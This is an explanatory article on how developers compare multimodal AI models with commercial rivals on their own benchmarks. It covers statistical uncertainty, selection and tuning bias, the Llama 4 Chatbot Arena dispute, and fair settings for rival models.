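# Comparing a multimodal model with commercial rivals on its developers' own benchmark

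## The claim that a model beats a commercial rival, and what it assumes

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes or produces images, video or audio as well as text. Duan, Fang and colleagues noted in *VLMEvalKit* (2024) that most research has gone into models that read images together with text. A user can give such a model a photograph of a receipt and ask for the total, or a scanned contract and ask for its text.

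Developers compare these models with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of test items and a rule for scoring the answers. Duan and colleagues maintain a software toolkit that runs more than 200 models on more than 80 benchmarks. In this toolkit, an item typically holds a question, one or more images, a reference answer and, for multiple-choice questions, the options. A program, a person or another model checks each answer against the reference, and a metric combines the results into one figure, often the percentage correct. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) write that benchmarks are also central to the marketing of new models and that, under the EU's AI Act, they help regulators decide which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

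Many of the best-known multimodal models are closed. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's product or a programming interface (API), which lets other programs send the model questions and receive its answers. The owner discloses neither the training data nor the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. *EMBER-Bench* (2026), a test of memory over long tasks, groups its 16 models into seven closed and nine open. People running a comparison can keep a copy of an open-weight model and rerun it years later, but they can test a closed model only in whatever version its owner is serving.

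An in-house benchmark is a test that the developers of one of the compared models built, or commissioned and controlled. Some developers publish theirs. Under the definition that Eriksson and colleagues use, a community of researchers typically chooses a benchmark as a shared framework for comparison. Researchers have not chosen an in-house benchmark this way, at least when its developers announce it. A neutral comparison is run by people with no stake in any of the systems. One example is the *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened in July 2026. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data that it keeps sequestered. The first tasks test vision-language models on images from quantum science, genomics and public safety.

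### Why developers build their own tests

Often no public benchmark tests what a model was built to do. The *Kwai Keye-VL Technical Report* (2025), which describes a multimodal model from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou, criticizes public benchmarks for being mostly in English, rarely covering short video, and using simple question formats. Kuaishou published its own test, with 1,840 items in six tasks, including deciding whether several clips share a topic and predicting whether a video will earn a high rate of likes. Probably no one else would have written those questions. Developers of text-only models also write their own tests. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026), for example, pairs public benchmarks with internal ones for Korean.

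Public tests also become less useful over time. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models score near its ceiling and their scores no longer separate them reliably. Of the 60 text benchmarks they examined, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Vision-language benchmarks show a similar pattern. Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *MMGist*, ran 12 models from five providers on the 23,250 items of 18 widely used vision-language benchmarks, and the models' average accuracy was above 90% on 49.7% of the items. Such items make a test longer but add almost nothing to the comparison. Some developers have stopped reporting the older tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no scores for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, or on MATH-500,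 a set of mathematics problems, though it notes that developers may also omit a benchmark for strategic reasons.

Benchmarks also contain errors. In the audit by Yuan and colleagues, all 12 models failed 695 items, and a manual check found 27.8% of those items defective. Typical defects were a wrong reference answer, an ambiguous question, or a scoring rule that missed correct answers worded differently. These defective items were a small part of the whole pool. But after the team removed items that models could answer without the image and items that nearly every model solved, 8,831 remained, and models and human experts together rejected 1,569 of them, or about 18%. Errors are therefore disproportionately common among the harder items, which are the ones that separate strong models. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) includes label errors, saturation and the dominance of English among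 its reasons for internal testing.

Another concern is contamination, the presence of test items or close variants in a model's training data. Published items can end up in that data, and a model trained on a question may score well without having the ability being tested. The Keye-VL developers list contamination first among their reasons.

These are all respectable reasons to build a test, but weaker reasons to trust it indefinitely. Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and number of items predicted saturation best, and that hiding the test data made no measurable difference, although only four of their 60 benchmarks were private. None of these reasons requires the developers who write the test to also run the comparison on it.

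### A typical claim

The usual claim is that a model is better than a commercial rival at some ability because it scores higher on its developers' own benchmark. *dots.ocr* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a clear example. It presents a model of the same name, built at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. The model has about three billion parameters and turns the image of a page into structured text, including its tables, formulas and reading order. Existing tests consisted mostly of English and Chinese documents, so the developers built XDocParse from real documents in 126 languages. Its main metric is edit distance, roughly the share of characters one would have to change to turn the model's output into the reference text, so lower is better. Their model scored 0.177, while the best of the four rivals, Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.251. The developers concluded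 from this that dots.ocr leads in multilingual document parsing.

The same developers also ran OmniDocBench, a public test that another team had built. There, dots.ocr again beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, with an error of 0.125 against 0.148 in English and 0.160 against 0.212 in Chinese, which supports the claim. The size of the lead is less certain. Compared with Gemini, dots.ocr had about 30% less error on the in-house test, but 25% less on the public test in Chinese and 16% less in English. On the Chinese documents, another closed model, ByteDance's Doubao 1.5, nearly matched it at 0.162. A larger lead across 126 languages may be real, since the developers trained dots.ocr for that purpose, but the public test cannot show whether it is, because it does not cover those languages.

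### How much of a lead could be luck

A reader can first ask whether the lead is larger than chance would produce, before turning to the developers' conduct. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. A model's score on the benchmark is then an estimate of its score on that population. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the population score, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate.

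Take an invented benchmark of 200 items on which the developers' model scores 80% and the commercial rival 70%. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two scores as fractions, *n* is the number of items, and the scores are independent, the standard error of the lead is

SE (unpaired) = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n* ]

which here gives √(0.16/200 + 0.21/200) = 0.043, or 4.3 points. The 95% interval for the 10-point lead runs from roughly 2 to 18 points. The first model is probably better on questions of this kind, but the data fit a trivial advantage about as well as a very large one. Near the ceiling, small leads mean even less: with scores of 95% and 93% on the same 200 items, the standard error is about 2.4 points, which is more than the lead.

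The formula ignores something useful, however. Both models answered the same items, and items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. If the comparison goes item by item, much of this shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose that both models solved 130 of the 200 items, that neither solved 30, that only the first model solved another 30, and that only the rival solved the last 10. The totals are still 80% and 70%. Miller's paired method takes the difference between the two models on each item (+1, 0 or −1 when answers are simply right or wrong) and computes the standard error of the average difference. Writing *b* for the number of items that only the first model solved and *c* for the number that only the second solved, this comes to

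SE (paired) = √{ [ (*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)² ] / *n* }

apart from a negligible correction for using a sample. With *b* = 30 and *c* = 10 the result is √[(0.20 − 0.01)/200] = 0.031, or 3.1 points, and the interval narrows to about 4 to 16 points.

This calculation needs the item-by-item results, or at least the counts *b* and *c*. If developers publish only totals, readers must use the wider interval. Error bars on each model's own score are not enough either. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that one error bar per model cannot in general serve for every comparison in a list, because the error of a difference depends on the particular pair.

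The true uncertainty can be larger than either formula suggests when items come in groups, such as several questions about the same image, because a model tends to get the answers within a group right or wrong together. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error of a single score, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Models also tend to give different answers when asked the same question twice. The standard error already includes that variation, and testers can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the results. To reduce the uncertainty that comes from which questions were chosen, they need more questions.

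### Seven assumptions between the score and the conclusion

A narrow interval means only that the result would probably change little if the same people wrote another 200 questions in the same way and ran the same two models under the same conditions. If those conditions favour one model, a bigger benchmark only measures the favoured result more precisely. To conclude from a higher score that a model is better at the ability being tested, a reader has to accept seven further assumptions.

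1. The developers' choices did not tilt the result. Whoever builds a benchmark picks the items, the rivals and the headline metric, often knowing what their own model does well. For XDocParse, Li and colleagues made all of these choices.

2. The rival had an equal chance. Instructions, image resolution and limits on the length of an answer can all move a score, and a figure copied from another report may come from different conditions. Türkoğlu (2026), in *The novelty exposed*, examined 40 technical reports on open-weight language models, using other language models to code them. Only eight reran the rival models under one setup, and 22 took some or all of the comparison scores from other reports.

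3. Neither model had seen the items. Xiaohongshu's team trained dots.ocr on pages from millions of PDFs, so the comparison assumes that no XDocParse page, or near copy of one, was among them. It assumes the same of Gemini's training data, which Google does not disclose.

4. "Zero-shot" means the same for both. Developers use the term of a model tested without examples of the task, or without training on it, and those are different conditions. The final training of dots.ocr used about 300,000 samples for document parsing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro is a general-purpose model. Neither may need a worked example in its instructions, but only one of them is a specialist.

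5. The items test the named ability. A question about a picture may be answerable from its wording alone, in which case a correct answer is no evidence that the model can see.

6. Grading was fair. The reference answers have to be right, and the scoring must not reward one model's habits of expression. Edit distance, for instance, penalises a correct table in an unexpected notation unless the scoring program converts it first.

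7. Others can check. That takes the items, the instructions, the models' answers and a rival that still exists in the form tested. Some owners offer a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of a closed model, but *EMBER-Bench* had to test some models under names with no fixed version behind them, and its results for those models hold only for the period of testing. Outside checks are uncommon in any case: eight of the 40 reports in Türkoğlu's sample included an evaluation by a third party. Common rules are still at the drafting stage. When NIST asked for comments on its draft guidance in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

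## How developers' choices favour their own models

A comparison can favour the people who run it even when nobody cheats, and statisticians had worked out how before multimodal models of this kind existed. Nothing suggests that the developers of dots.ocr made their choices for XDocParse dishonestly.

*A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) sets three conditions for a neutral comparison. The article's main purpose must be the comparison itself, not the introduction of a new method. Its authors must be reasonably neutral; someone who published one of the competing methods six months ago is probably less neutral than someone who has used several of them as a consultant. The authors must also choose the data, methods and measures of success on rational grounds. A company that announces a model with results on its own benchmark can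 meet the third condition but fails the first two, however careful it is. Boulesteix and colleagues would treat such results as an illustration that the model is promising and leave the neutral comparison to other teams.

### How a comparison tilts without fraud

The same three statisticians surveyed 55 articles, published between 2010 and 2012, that compared classification methods (programs that sort cases into categories) on real data. In 43 of them, the researchers introduced a new method, and none reported that it did worse than existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and five of those named no clear winner. The new methods' record does not prove that any single comparison was unfair, because researchers seldom publish ideas that fail. Boulesteix and colleagues imagine ten teams with the same useless idea. Eight get poor results and publish nothing, one gets lucky,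 and one adjusts the method until it seems to work, so readers see only the two apparent successes.

Something similar can happen inside one team, starting with the choice of data. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, describe honest researchers who see a bad result on one data set, notice that the data set has an unusual property, and drop it for that reason, although they had not listed that property as a reason for exclusion beforehand. The developers of a document benchmark could do this with a batch of faint scans. The scans may really be too faint to use, but the developers are unlikely to look for faint scans among the pages where their own model did well.

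A team that gets a surprisingly bad score from its own method looks for a bug, but it tends to accept such a score from a rival's method. Researchers also know their own method better, so they may run the others with poor settings without realising it.

Tuning against the test is harder to see from outside. Most methods improve by trial and error, and a team that keeps checking its progress on the same data gradually fits the method to those data. If developers run their in-house benchmark every week and keep whatever changes raise the score, the benchmark shapes the model even if no test item enters the training data. The commercial rival's developers had no such opportunity. Finally, when reporting results, a team can choose among metrics, subsets of the data and versions of the model after seeing all the scores.

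The 2017 paper proposes remedies taken from clinical trials. Before the test, researchers would write down which data qualify and which measure is the main one, and they would explain every later exclusion. They could also label the methods A, B and C, so that whoever decides whether to check a bad result for bugs does not know which method produced it. Model developers could adopt most of these measures easily. Developers' models do not always lead on their own benchmarks. When OpenAI published GDPval, its test of professional work, a rival's model came first.

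### How large the effect was in genomics

Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues measured this effect in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (2021). They studied software that cleans the raw data from a chip measuring methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, at about 450,000 sites. Researchers had published dozens of such methods and compared them repeatedly.

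Buchka and colleagues looked for pairs of methods, one older and one newer, that were compared both in the paper introducing the newer method and in at least one later paper by people who had developed neither. Some of these later papers introduced a third method. The team still counted them as neutral for that pair, because the researchers' stake was in the third method and not in which of the earlier two did better. The team found 27 relevant papers and 19 usable pairs.

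The newer methods ranked better in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%) in the papers that introduced those methods, and in 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) in the later neutral comparisons, counting a tie as half.

If new methods were on average no better than old ones, they would win about half the time. In a field that makes progress, one would hope for a somewhat higher rate, and Buchka and colleagues interpreted the neutral figure as a sign that newer methods really were better on average. The newer methods' win rate was 14 points above 50% in neutral comparisons and 45 points above it in comparisons by their own developers, so roughly a third of the apparent superiority remained when other people did the comparing. Progress over time cannot explain the difference, because both figures cover the same pairs.

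Many of the papers contained several experiments, which the team also counted individually. The newer method was favoured in 83.2% of the developers' own 164 experiments and in 61.2% of the 667 neutral ones. The margin above 50% in the neutral experiments was again about a third of that in the developers' own. The developers' percentage was lower than in the count by paper, which shows that many developers did report some experiments that their method lost.

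These numbers are rough, and Buchka and colleagues describe the study as illustrative. They did not search the literature systematically, the person extracting the results knew which papers were neutral, and they recorded only who won, not by how much. The comparisons overlap so heavily that the team could not calculate confidence intervals. The direction of the effect probably holds for multimodal models, but it would be a mistake to apply the percentages to them. Developers of an in-house benchmark may well have more room for choice than most of these authors had, since they also write the test items.

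### Choosing the items

Builders of hard benchmarks often discard questions that current models can already answer, so that the test does not saturate within months. In *Benchmarking is Broken*, Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object to how the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, did this. They report that the organisers picked five models and kept only questions that all five failed. This filter would partly explain those models' low scores and give any other model an artificial advantage over them.

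In a hypothetical example, models A and B each answer 500 of 1,000 candidate questions correctly, with 250 answered by both. The developers then remove every question that B answered. A answers half of the remaining 500 and B answers none, although the two models are equally good. Wohnig and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the developers keep only questions that A solves and B fails. With real models the gap would be smaller than in either example, because B would get some of the remaining questions right on a second attempt and because strong models tend to fail on the same questions.

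Filtering out the questions that a model can answer puts that model at a disadvantage on the benchmark. Two models that were not used in the filter can still be compared fairly, though a successor to one of the filtering models may share some of its weaknesses. Readers therefore need to know which models the developers used to filter an in-house benchmark. If the developers removed questions that the commercial rival could answer but did not do the same for their own model, some of their model's lead comes from the filter. If they filtered with only their own model, the disadvantage falls on it instead.

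Some builders remove only questions that every compared model solves. This treats the models equally, but it makes the lead look bigger. In the 200-item example from the previous section, removing the 130 items that both models solved lowers the scores from 80% and 70% to 43% and 14%. The lead grows from 10 points to 29, although the models still differ on the same 40 items.

### When a language model writes the test

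Writing hundreds of questions by hand is slow, and developers increasingly have a language model do it. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this favours the model that does the writing, using translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language. All three models translated every text, and the model that had written the texts also graded the translations. For each model, the team subtracted its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks from its rank on its own. Rank 1 is best, so a negative result means that a model did better on its own benchmark.

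Across the four languages, each model ranked first on average on the benchmark it had written and graded. The differences were −0.26 ranks for Gemini, −0.29 for GPT-4.1 and −0.55 for Claude. To separate the effect of writing from that of grading, the team had an unrelated scoring program judge the translations. The differences shrank to −0.12 for Gemini, −0.24 for GPT-4.1 and −0.09 for Claude. Writing the questions therefore seems to account for most of GPT-4.1's advantage but little of Claude's, and grading for the rest.

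Xu and colleagues trace the effect of authorship to repetition. Each model's texts resembled one another, even across topics, more than they resembled its rivals' texts. In 22.3% of Gemini's texts, the writing broke down into repeated phrases, and a model translated its own broken text better than its rivals did. Selecting more varied texts reduced the bias somewhat. The team chose languages in which models write poorly because all three models translated widely used languages almost perfectly, which left little difference to measure. Gemini showed no such bias in Kurdish, the best-resourced of the four languages. A benchmark of English questions about photographs might therefore show much less self-bias, though the team also found it in a test with open-ended chat questions.

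In *SemVerBench*, Chen and Liu (2026) looked for the same bias and found no statistically significant sign of it. Each of their 240 items is a question about whether a given software version satisfies a stated requirement, such as "at least 2.0 but below 3". A quarter of the items came from official test suites, and Claude, GPT and Gemini models each generated another quarter from identical instructions. Chen and Liu discarded the models' suggested answers and took the correct ones from two independent programs, keeping an item only if both programs agreed. They compared each model's accuracy on the 60 items from its own family with its accuracy on the 120 items from the other two.

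| Model | Own family's items | Other families' items | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.0% | 86.9% | +3.1 |
| Claude Sonnet | 84.4% | 81.7% | +2.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.4% | 74.7% | +4.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.4% | 74.4% | +10.0 |
| GPT-4o | 80.6% | 72.2% | +8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 83.9% | −13.9 |

Only Gemini's difference was significant (*p* = 0.02), and it was in the opposite direction to self-favouring. But 60 items are too few to be conclusive. At accuracies around 80%, the standard error of each difference is about 6 points, so a true advantage of 10 points would be missed roughly two times in three. The 95% interval for GPT-4.1's difference runs from about −2 to +22 points. Detecting a 10-point advantage four times out of five would take about 190 items from the model's own family and twice as many from the others.

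The design also does not separate self-favouring from question difficulty. If Gemini wrote the hardest questions, it would do worse on its own questions, and every other model would do worse on questions it had not written, which is the pattern in the table. Chen and Liu's result is therefore only weak evidence against the bias that Xu and colleagues found, but it fits Xu and colleagues' explanation of that bias. A true-or-false question about version numbers leaves a model little room for its own style, and programs supplied the answers, so no model graded itself.

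Some benchmark builders already rely on models this way. In *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the tasks, tests and attacks for a code-security benchmark, then scored GPT-5 and other models on it. They checked the quality of the generated tests by comparing them with tests written by human experts, but good tests can still suit one model better than another. Developers who use a model to write items can record each item's author and publish the scores by author, as Chen and Liu did.

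### Reporting the best of many attempts

Developers usually train many versions of a model, test them, and release the one they like best. If they publish the winner's score from that same test, it will be too high on average, even when no version is better than any other.

Suppose that *N* variants all have the same true score *θ*, and that each measured score misses *θ* by an independent random error that follows a bell curve with standard error SE. One score on its own equals *θ* on average. The highest of the *N* scores averages

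*θ* + *m*(*N*) × SE

where *m*(*N*) is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. On a 200-item test with a true score of 80%, one standard error is 2.8 points, which gives these values:

| Variants tested | *m*(*N*) | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 81.6% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 84.4% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 85.7% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 86.4% |

The best of 27 equally good variants therefore scores, on average, about two standard errors above their true score. Any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring that high, but the chance that at least one of the 27 does is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. Error bars don't correct for this, because a 95% interval around a single score lies entirely above the true value 2.5% of the time, while the interval around the best of 27 does so about half the time.

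The table overstates the excess for variants that answer the same questions. If the 200 items happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, so picking the highest gains nothing from that luck. When the errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). With *ρ* = 0.5, the best of 27 would average 84% instead of 85.7%.

Real variants also differ in quality, so the top-scoring variant owes its score partly to quality and partly to luck. Retesting it on fresh items removes the effect of luck while preserving the effect of quality. On an in-house benchmark, only the developers can choose a variant by its score, because the rival's owner normally settled on a version to release without seeing the test. The comparison therefore sets the best of several attempts against a single one.

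### Llama 4 and Chatbot Arena

In 2025 this statistical issue became the subject of a public dispute. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Its operators, then called LMArena and now Arena, turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength *π*ᵢ and sets the probability that it beats model *j* at *π*ᵢ/(*π*ᵢ + *π*ⱼ). A 100-point lead on the resulting scale means winning about 64% of the votes. The companies whose models compete there don't write the questions or run the site, so this was a third party's leaderboard, not an in-house benchmark.

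In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies had tested many unreleased variants under code names and published only the scores they wanted. In the run-up to releasing Llama 4, its family of open-weight models that read images as well as text, Meta had 27 private variants on the main site and another 16 on the separate vision leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main site, the start-up Reka had one, and academic laboratories had none. The paper's NeurIPS abstract describes one provider that tested 27 variants before making one model public, which ranked second.

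The team identified the variants by asking each model who had made it, so the counts are approximate. The team is also not neutral by the standard of Boulesteix and colleagues, because several members work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard. The team acknowledges this in the paper.

Meta's public entry on the leaderboard also differed from the version of Llama 4 Maverick that people could download. In April 2025, the leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They promised to add the downloadable version.

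Singh and colleagues simulated the benefit of private testing using variants whose scores were scattered around an average of 1200. The paper gives the gain as about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary, but about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text. A second simulation showed how a weaker family of models with many private attempts could overtake a stronger family with only one.

The team then submitted real models. Two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The intervals around the identical copies' scores were about 20 points either way, so a 17-point gap is within normal chance variation. This is consistent with the team's argument, since a company that can discard the lower score benefits from that variation.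 The 38-point gap between the 32B versions is a little over two standard errors of the difference and probably reflects some real difference between them.

### Unequal access to the votes and questions

Private testing also gave companies data. A company that serves its model through its own API sees every question that Arena visitors send to that model, and each extra variant brings more questions. The team estimated that closed models received 61.4% of all the data, including 20.4% for OpenAI and 19.2% for Google. A group of 83 open-weight models received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of the contests, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%.

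Old questions are useful because visitors repeat some of them. Of the questions from December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To test how much such data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small language model on mixtures in which 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from the Arena. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions. The share of wins rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. General knowledge, as measured by the MMLU exam, did not improve, with scores of 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9% respectively.

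The site also retired open models at a higher rate than closed ones. The team counted 205 models that had almost stopped appearing in contests, including 80% of closed models and nearly 90% of open ones, although the official list of retired models had 47 names. The mix of questions changes over time, and a retired model's score can no longer reflect the change.

### The operators' reply

LMArena rejected most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that a policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It added that Cohere itself had tested nine such models since January 2025, counting vision models, which was more than OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also argued that the ArenaHard experiment did not show what would happen with human voters, because the experiment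 used a fixed set of questions and an AI judge. Finally, it complained that the paper put the share of open models at 8.8% when the official figure was 40.9%. That disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the paper's figure for open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

The Arena's operators objected mainly to the simulation. According to *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from their side, the original plot used scores drawn from a bell curve with an arbitrary width, and that width alone determined the result. The operators ran their own simulation with identical models and real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each. They added that even this gain fades, because voting continues after a model's release.

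The operators are closer to right about how much luck alone can add to a score. With 3,000 votes, the standard error of a score is about 6 points, so the formula gives a gain of roughly 14 points for the best of 50 variants, close to the operators' figure of 11. For the best of 20 variants to gain 50 points, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, much more than chance produces with that many votes. Most of such a gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

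The two sides disagree about whether such a gain is a problem. The technical note treats it as the purpose of a benchmark, which is to help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the variant that wins on the Arena is also better elsewhere and is the one users receive. The ArenaHard experiment gives some reason to doubt the first condition, and Llama 4 did not meet the second. More votes will not correct a score that a company earned by fitting its model to Arena voters. If one company tries 27 versions and another tries one, the ranking partly reflects the number of versions each tried.

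### What the Arena changed

The operators promised in their reply to mark some scores as provisional, but only for companies that had tested more than 10 variants in parallel. They adopted a broader rule. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since September 18, 2025, any model tested anonymously before its release carries a "preliminary" label until it receives enough new votes. This addresses the part of a score that is due to luck. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models.

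Arena has a specific rule to address the Llama 4 problem. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy as of April 2026, requires a company that wants a score before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can test it again. The later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps this rule.

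Companies may still test several variants and choose which to release, and Arena still shares the test results with them privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to limit the number of variants, suggesting three at a time, and to publish every score permanently, but Arena did neither. LMArena counted more than 300 private tests in its first two years, alongside more than 400 public models. Arena's *FAQ* explains that it earns money by selling evaluations to AI developers, which gives it a commercial relationship with the companies it ranks. A variant gets a public score only if its developer releases it, so readers of the leaderboard still cannot tell whether a model was the only candidate or the best of 27.

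## Giving the commercial model an equal chance

Once developers have chosen the items and a version of their own model, they have to decide how to run the rival fairly. They can test every model under identical conditions, with the same instructions, images and settings, or give each an equal opportunity by running it the way its own makers recommend, even if the settings then differ. The choice often makes little difference, but when the two standards conflict, it can decide which model wins.

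### One exam, three methods

Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam, is a hard case. *Gemini* (2023) reports results for three methods. The simplest is greedy decoding, in which the model gives one answer, always picking the most probable next piece of text. In the second, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer 32 times, and the most common answer counts. Google's researchers proposed the third method, uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought, which accepts the most common of the 32 answers only if enough of them agree and otherwise uses the greedy answer. They set the required level of agreement for each model using a separate set of validation questions.

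| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Most common of 32 answers | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Uncertainty-routed, 32 answers | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Within each row, both models used the same method, which roughly satisfies the standard of identical conditions, but the winner changes from row to row. Gemini seems to win under the standard of equal opportunity, since its best score is 2.7 points above GPT-4's best. But routing raised Gemini's score by 5 points over a plain vote and did not improve GPT-4's, and the people who devised it were working on Gemini. OpenAI's researchers might have found a method that suited GPT-4 if they had looked for one.

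The figures support the narrower conclusion that the two models were level when each gave one greedy answer, and that Gemini Ultra was ahead under a procedure that takes 32 samples per question. Google published all three rows, so readers can at least pick the one closest to their own use.

### Settings that can move a score

Multimodal models have more settings to match. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report*, on a vision-language model from ByteDance, has unusually informative notes about these settings. Its main table has 34 rows of public benchmark scores for Seed1.5-VL, four closed models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o) and the open-weight Qwen2.5-VL. ByteDance collected 33 of Gemini's 34 scores itself, through the API, in April 2025. That is better practice than copying scores from other reports, but it also means ByteDance chose the settings for its rivals.

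**Prompts and attempts.** On MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with images, the official scoring program could not read some of o1's answers. For example, o1 wrote "2kg" where the program required "2", or gave an option's value instead of its name. ByteDance wrote a prompt for o1 to avoid this problem, then used the same prompt for Seed1.5-VL and Gemini. Gemini scored 73.3%, Seed1.5-VL 68.7% and o1 63.2%. This comes close to providing both identical settings and equal opportunity, since all three models got the same prompt and ByteDance had written it to help a rival. It would be more worrying if developers refined a prompt on their own model for months and then used it unchanged on everyone else's. Each model's score counts one attempt per question. ByteDance used greedy decoding for every model except Claude. It put equal opportunity ahead of identical settings by running Claude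 in the recommended default mode, where the choice of words is partly random.

**Reasoning mode.** Some models can work through a problem at length before they answer. ByteDance ran Seed1.5-VL both with and without this "thinking" mode but lists each rival in only one mode. Counting ties, Seed1.5-VL has the best score in 21 of the 34 rows if we use the better of its two results, compared with 19 using only the thinking results and 17 using only the others. Listing both modes therefore adds two to four wins. Thinking sometimes lowered the score. On TextVQA, which asks about text in photographs, Seed1.5-VL scored 84.2% without thinking and 81.8% with it, and only the first figure beats Qwen's 83.5%.

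**Answer format.** Nine cells in the table have no score because the rival did not follow the required format. Seven of them are for LVIS-MG and RefCOCO, two tests in which a model has to locate an object and give the coordinates of a box around it. ByteDance's prompt for these tests asks for the coordinates between a particular pair of tags. Gemini is the only one of the five rivals with a valid score on LVIS-MG, so Seed1.5-VL placed first there by beating only Gemini. Marking the others invalid is fairer than giving them zero, because a model may have found the object and described its position in another way. Testers could check this by rewriting the prompt for each rival or converting its answers to the required format.

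A format problem can also produce a low score. Every other model in the table scored higher on DocVQA, a set of questions about document images, than on InfographicVQA, by roughly 6 to 21 points. GPT-4o scored 13 points lower on DocVQA (66.2%) than on InfographicVQA (79.2%). ByteDance's prompts for both tests ask for a single word or phrase. Most teams would look for a bug if their own model had produced that result, though GPT-4o may have been weak on these documents.

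**Image resolution.** Each model's software resizes an image before the model processes it, so models can receive the same file and still work from different pictures. Seed1.5-VL keeps an image close to its original size, while many other vision-language models shrink every image to a fixed square and may lose small print. If testers shrink the images beforehand to suit their own model, they remove detail that a rival could have used. It is usually better to send every model the full-size file.

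**Video frames.** Seed1.5-VL takes one frame per second from a video by default, two for tasks that need finer timing, and five for tasks such as counting or tracking motion. It can use at most 81,920 tokens (the units in which a model processes its input) on a video and uses at least 128 on each frame. This limits it to 640 frames, or 10 minutes and 40 seconds of video at one frame per second. For longer videos, it spaces the frames evenly across the whole video. Limiting a rival to the same 640 frames would make the conditions identical but would hold back a model that can handle more. In its own tests, ByteDance gave Seed1.5-VL two frames per second on four of the 19 video benchmarks, three on another, and one on the rest. Readers need the same figures for the rivals.

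Because of network timeouts and processing errors, ByteDance did not test some closed models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the full set of video benchmarks. The video table therefore compares Seed1.5-VL only with the best earlier result from any model on each benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro has the best earlier result on seven benchmarks and beats Seed1.5-VL on four of them. Seed1.5-VL wins 11 of the other 12, where Gemini may have scored lower than the listed model or may have no score. These gaps could partly explain ByteDance's claim to the best result on 14 of 19 video benchmarks.

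Google had released two preview versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, dated March 25 and May 6, 2025. ByteDance compared its model with the older one because that version scored higher (81.7% against 79.6%) on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. This choice favoured Google, although one benchmark is little evidence to base it on.

### PathChat and GPT-4V

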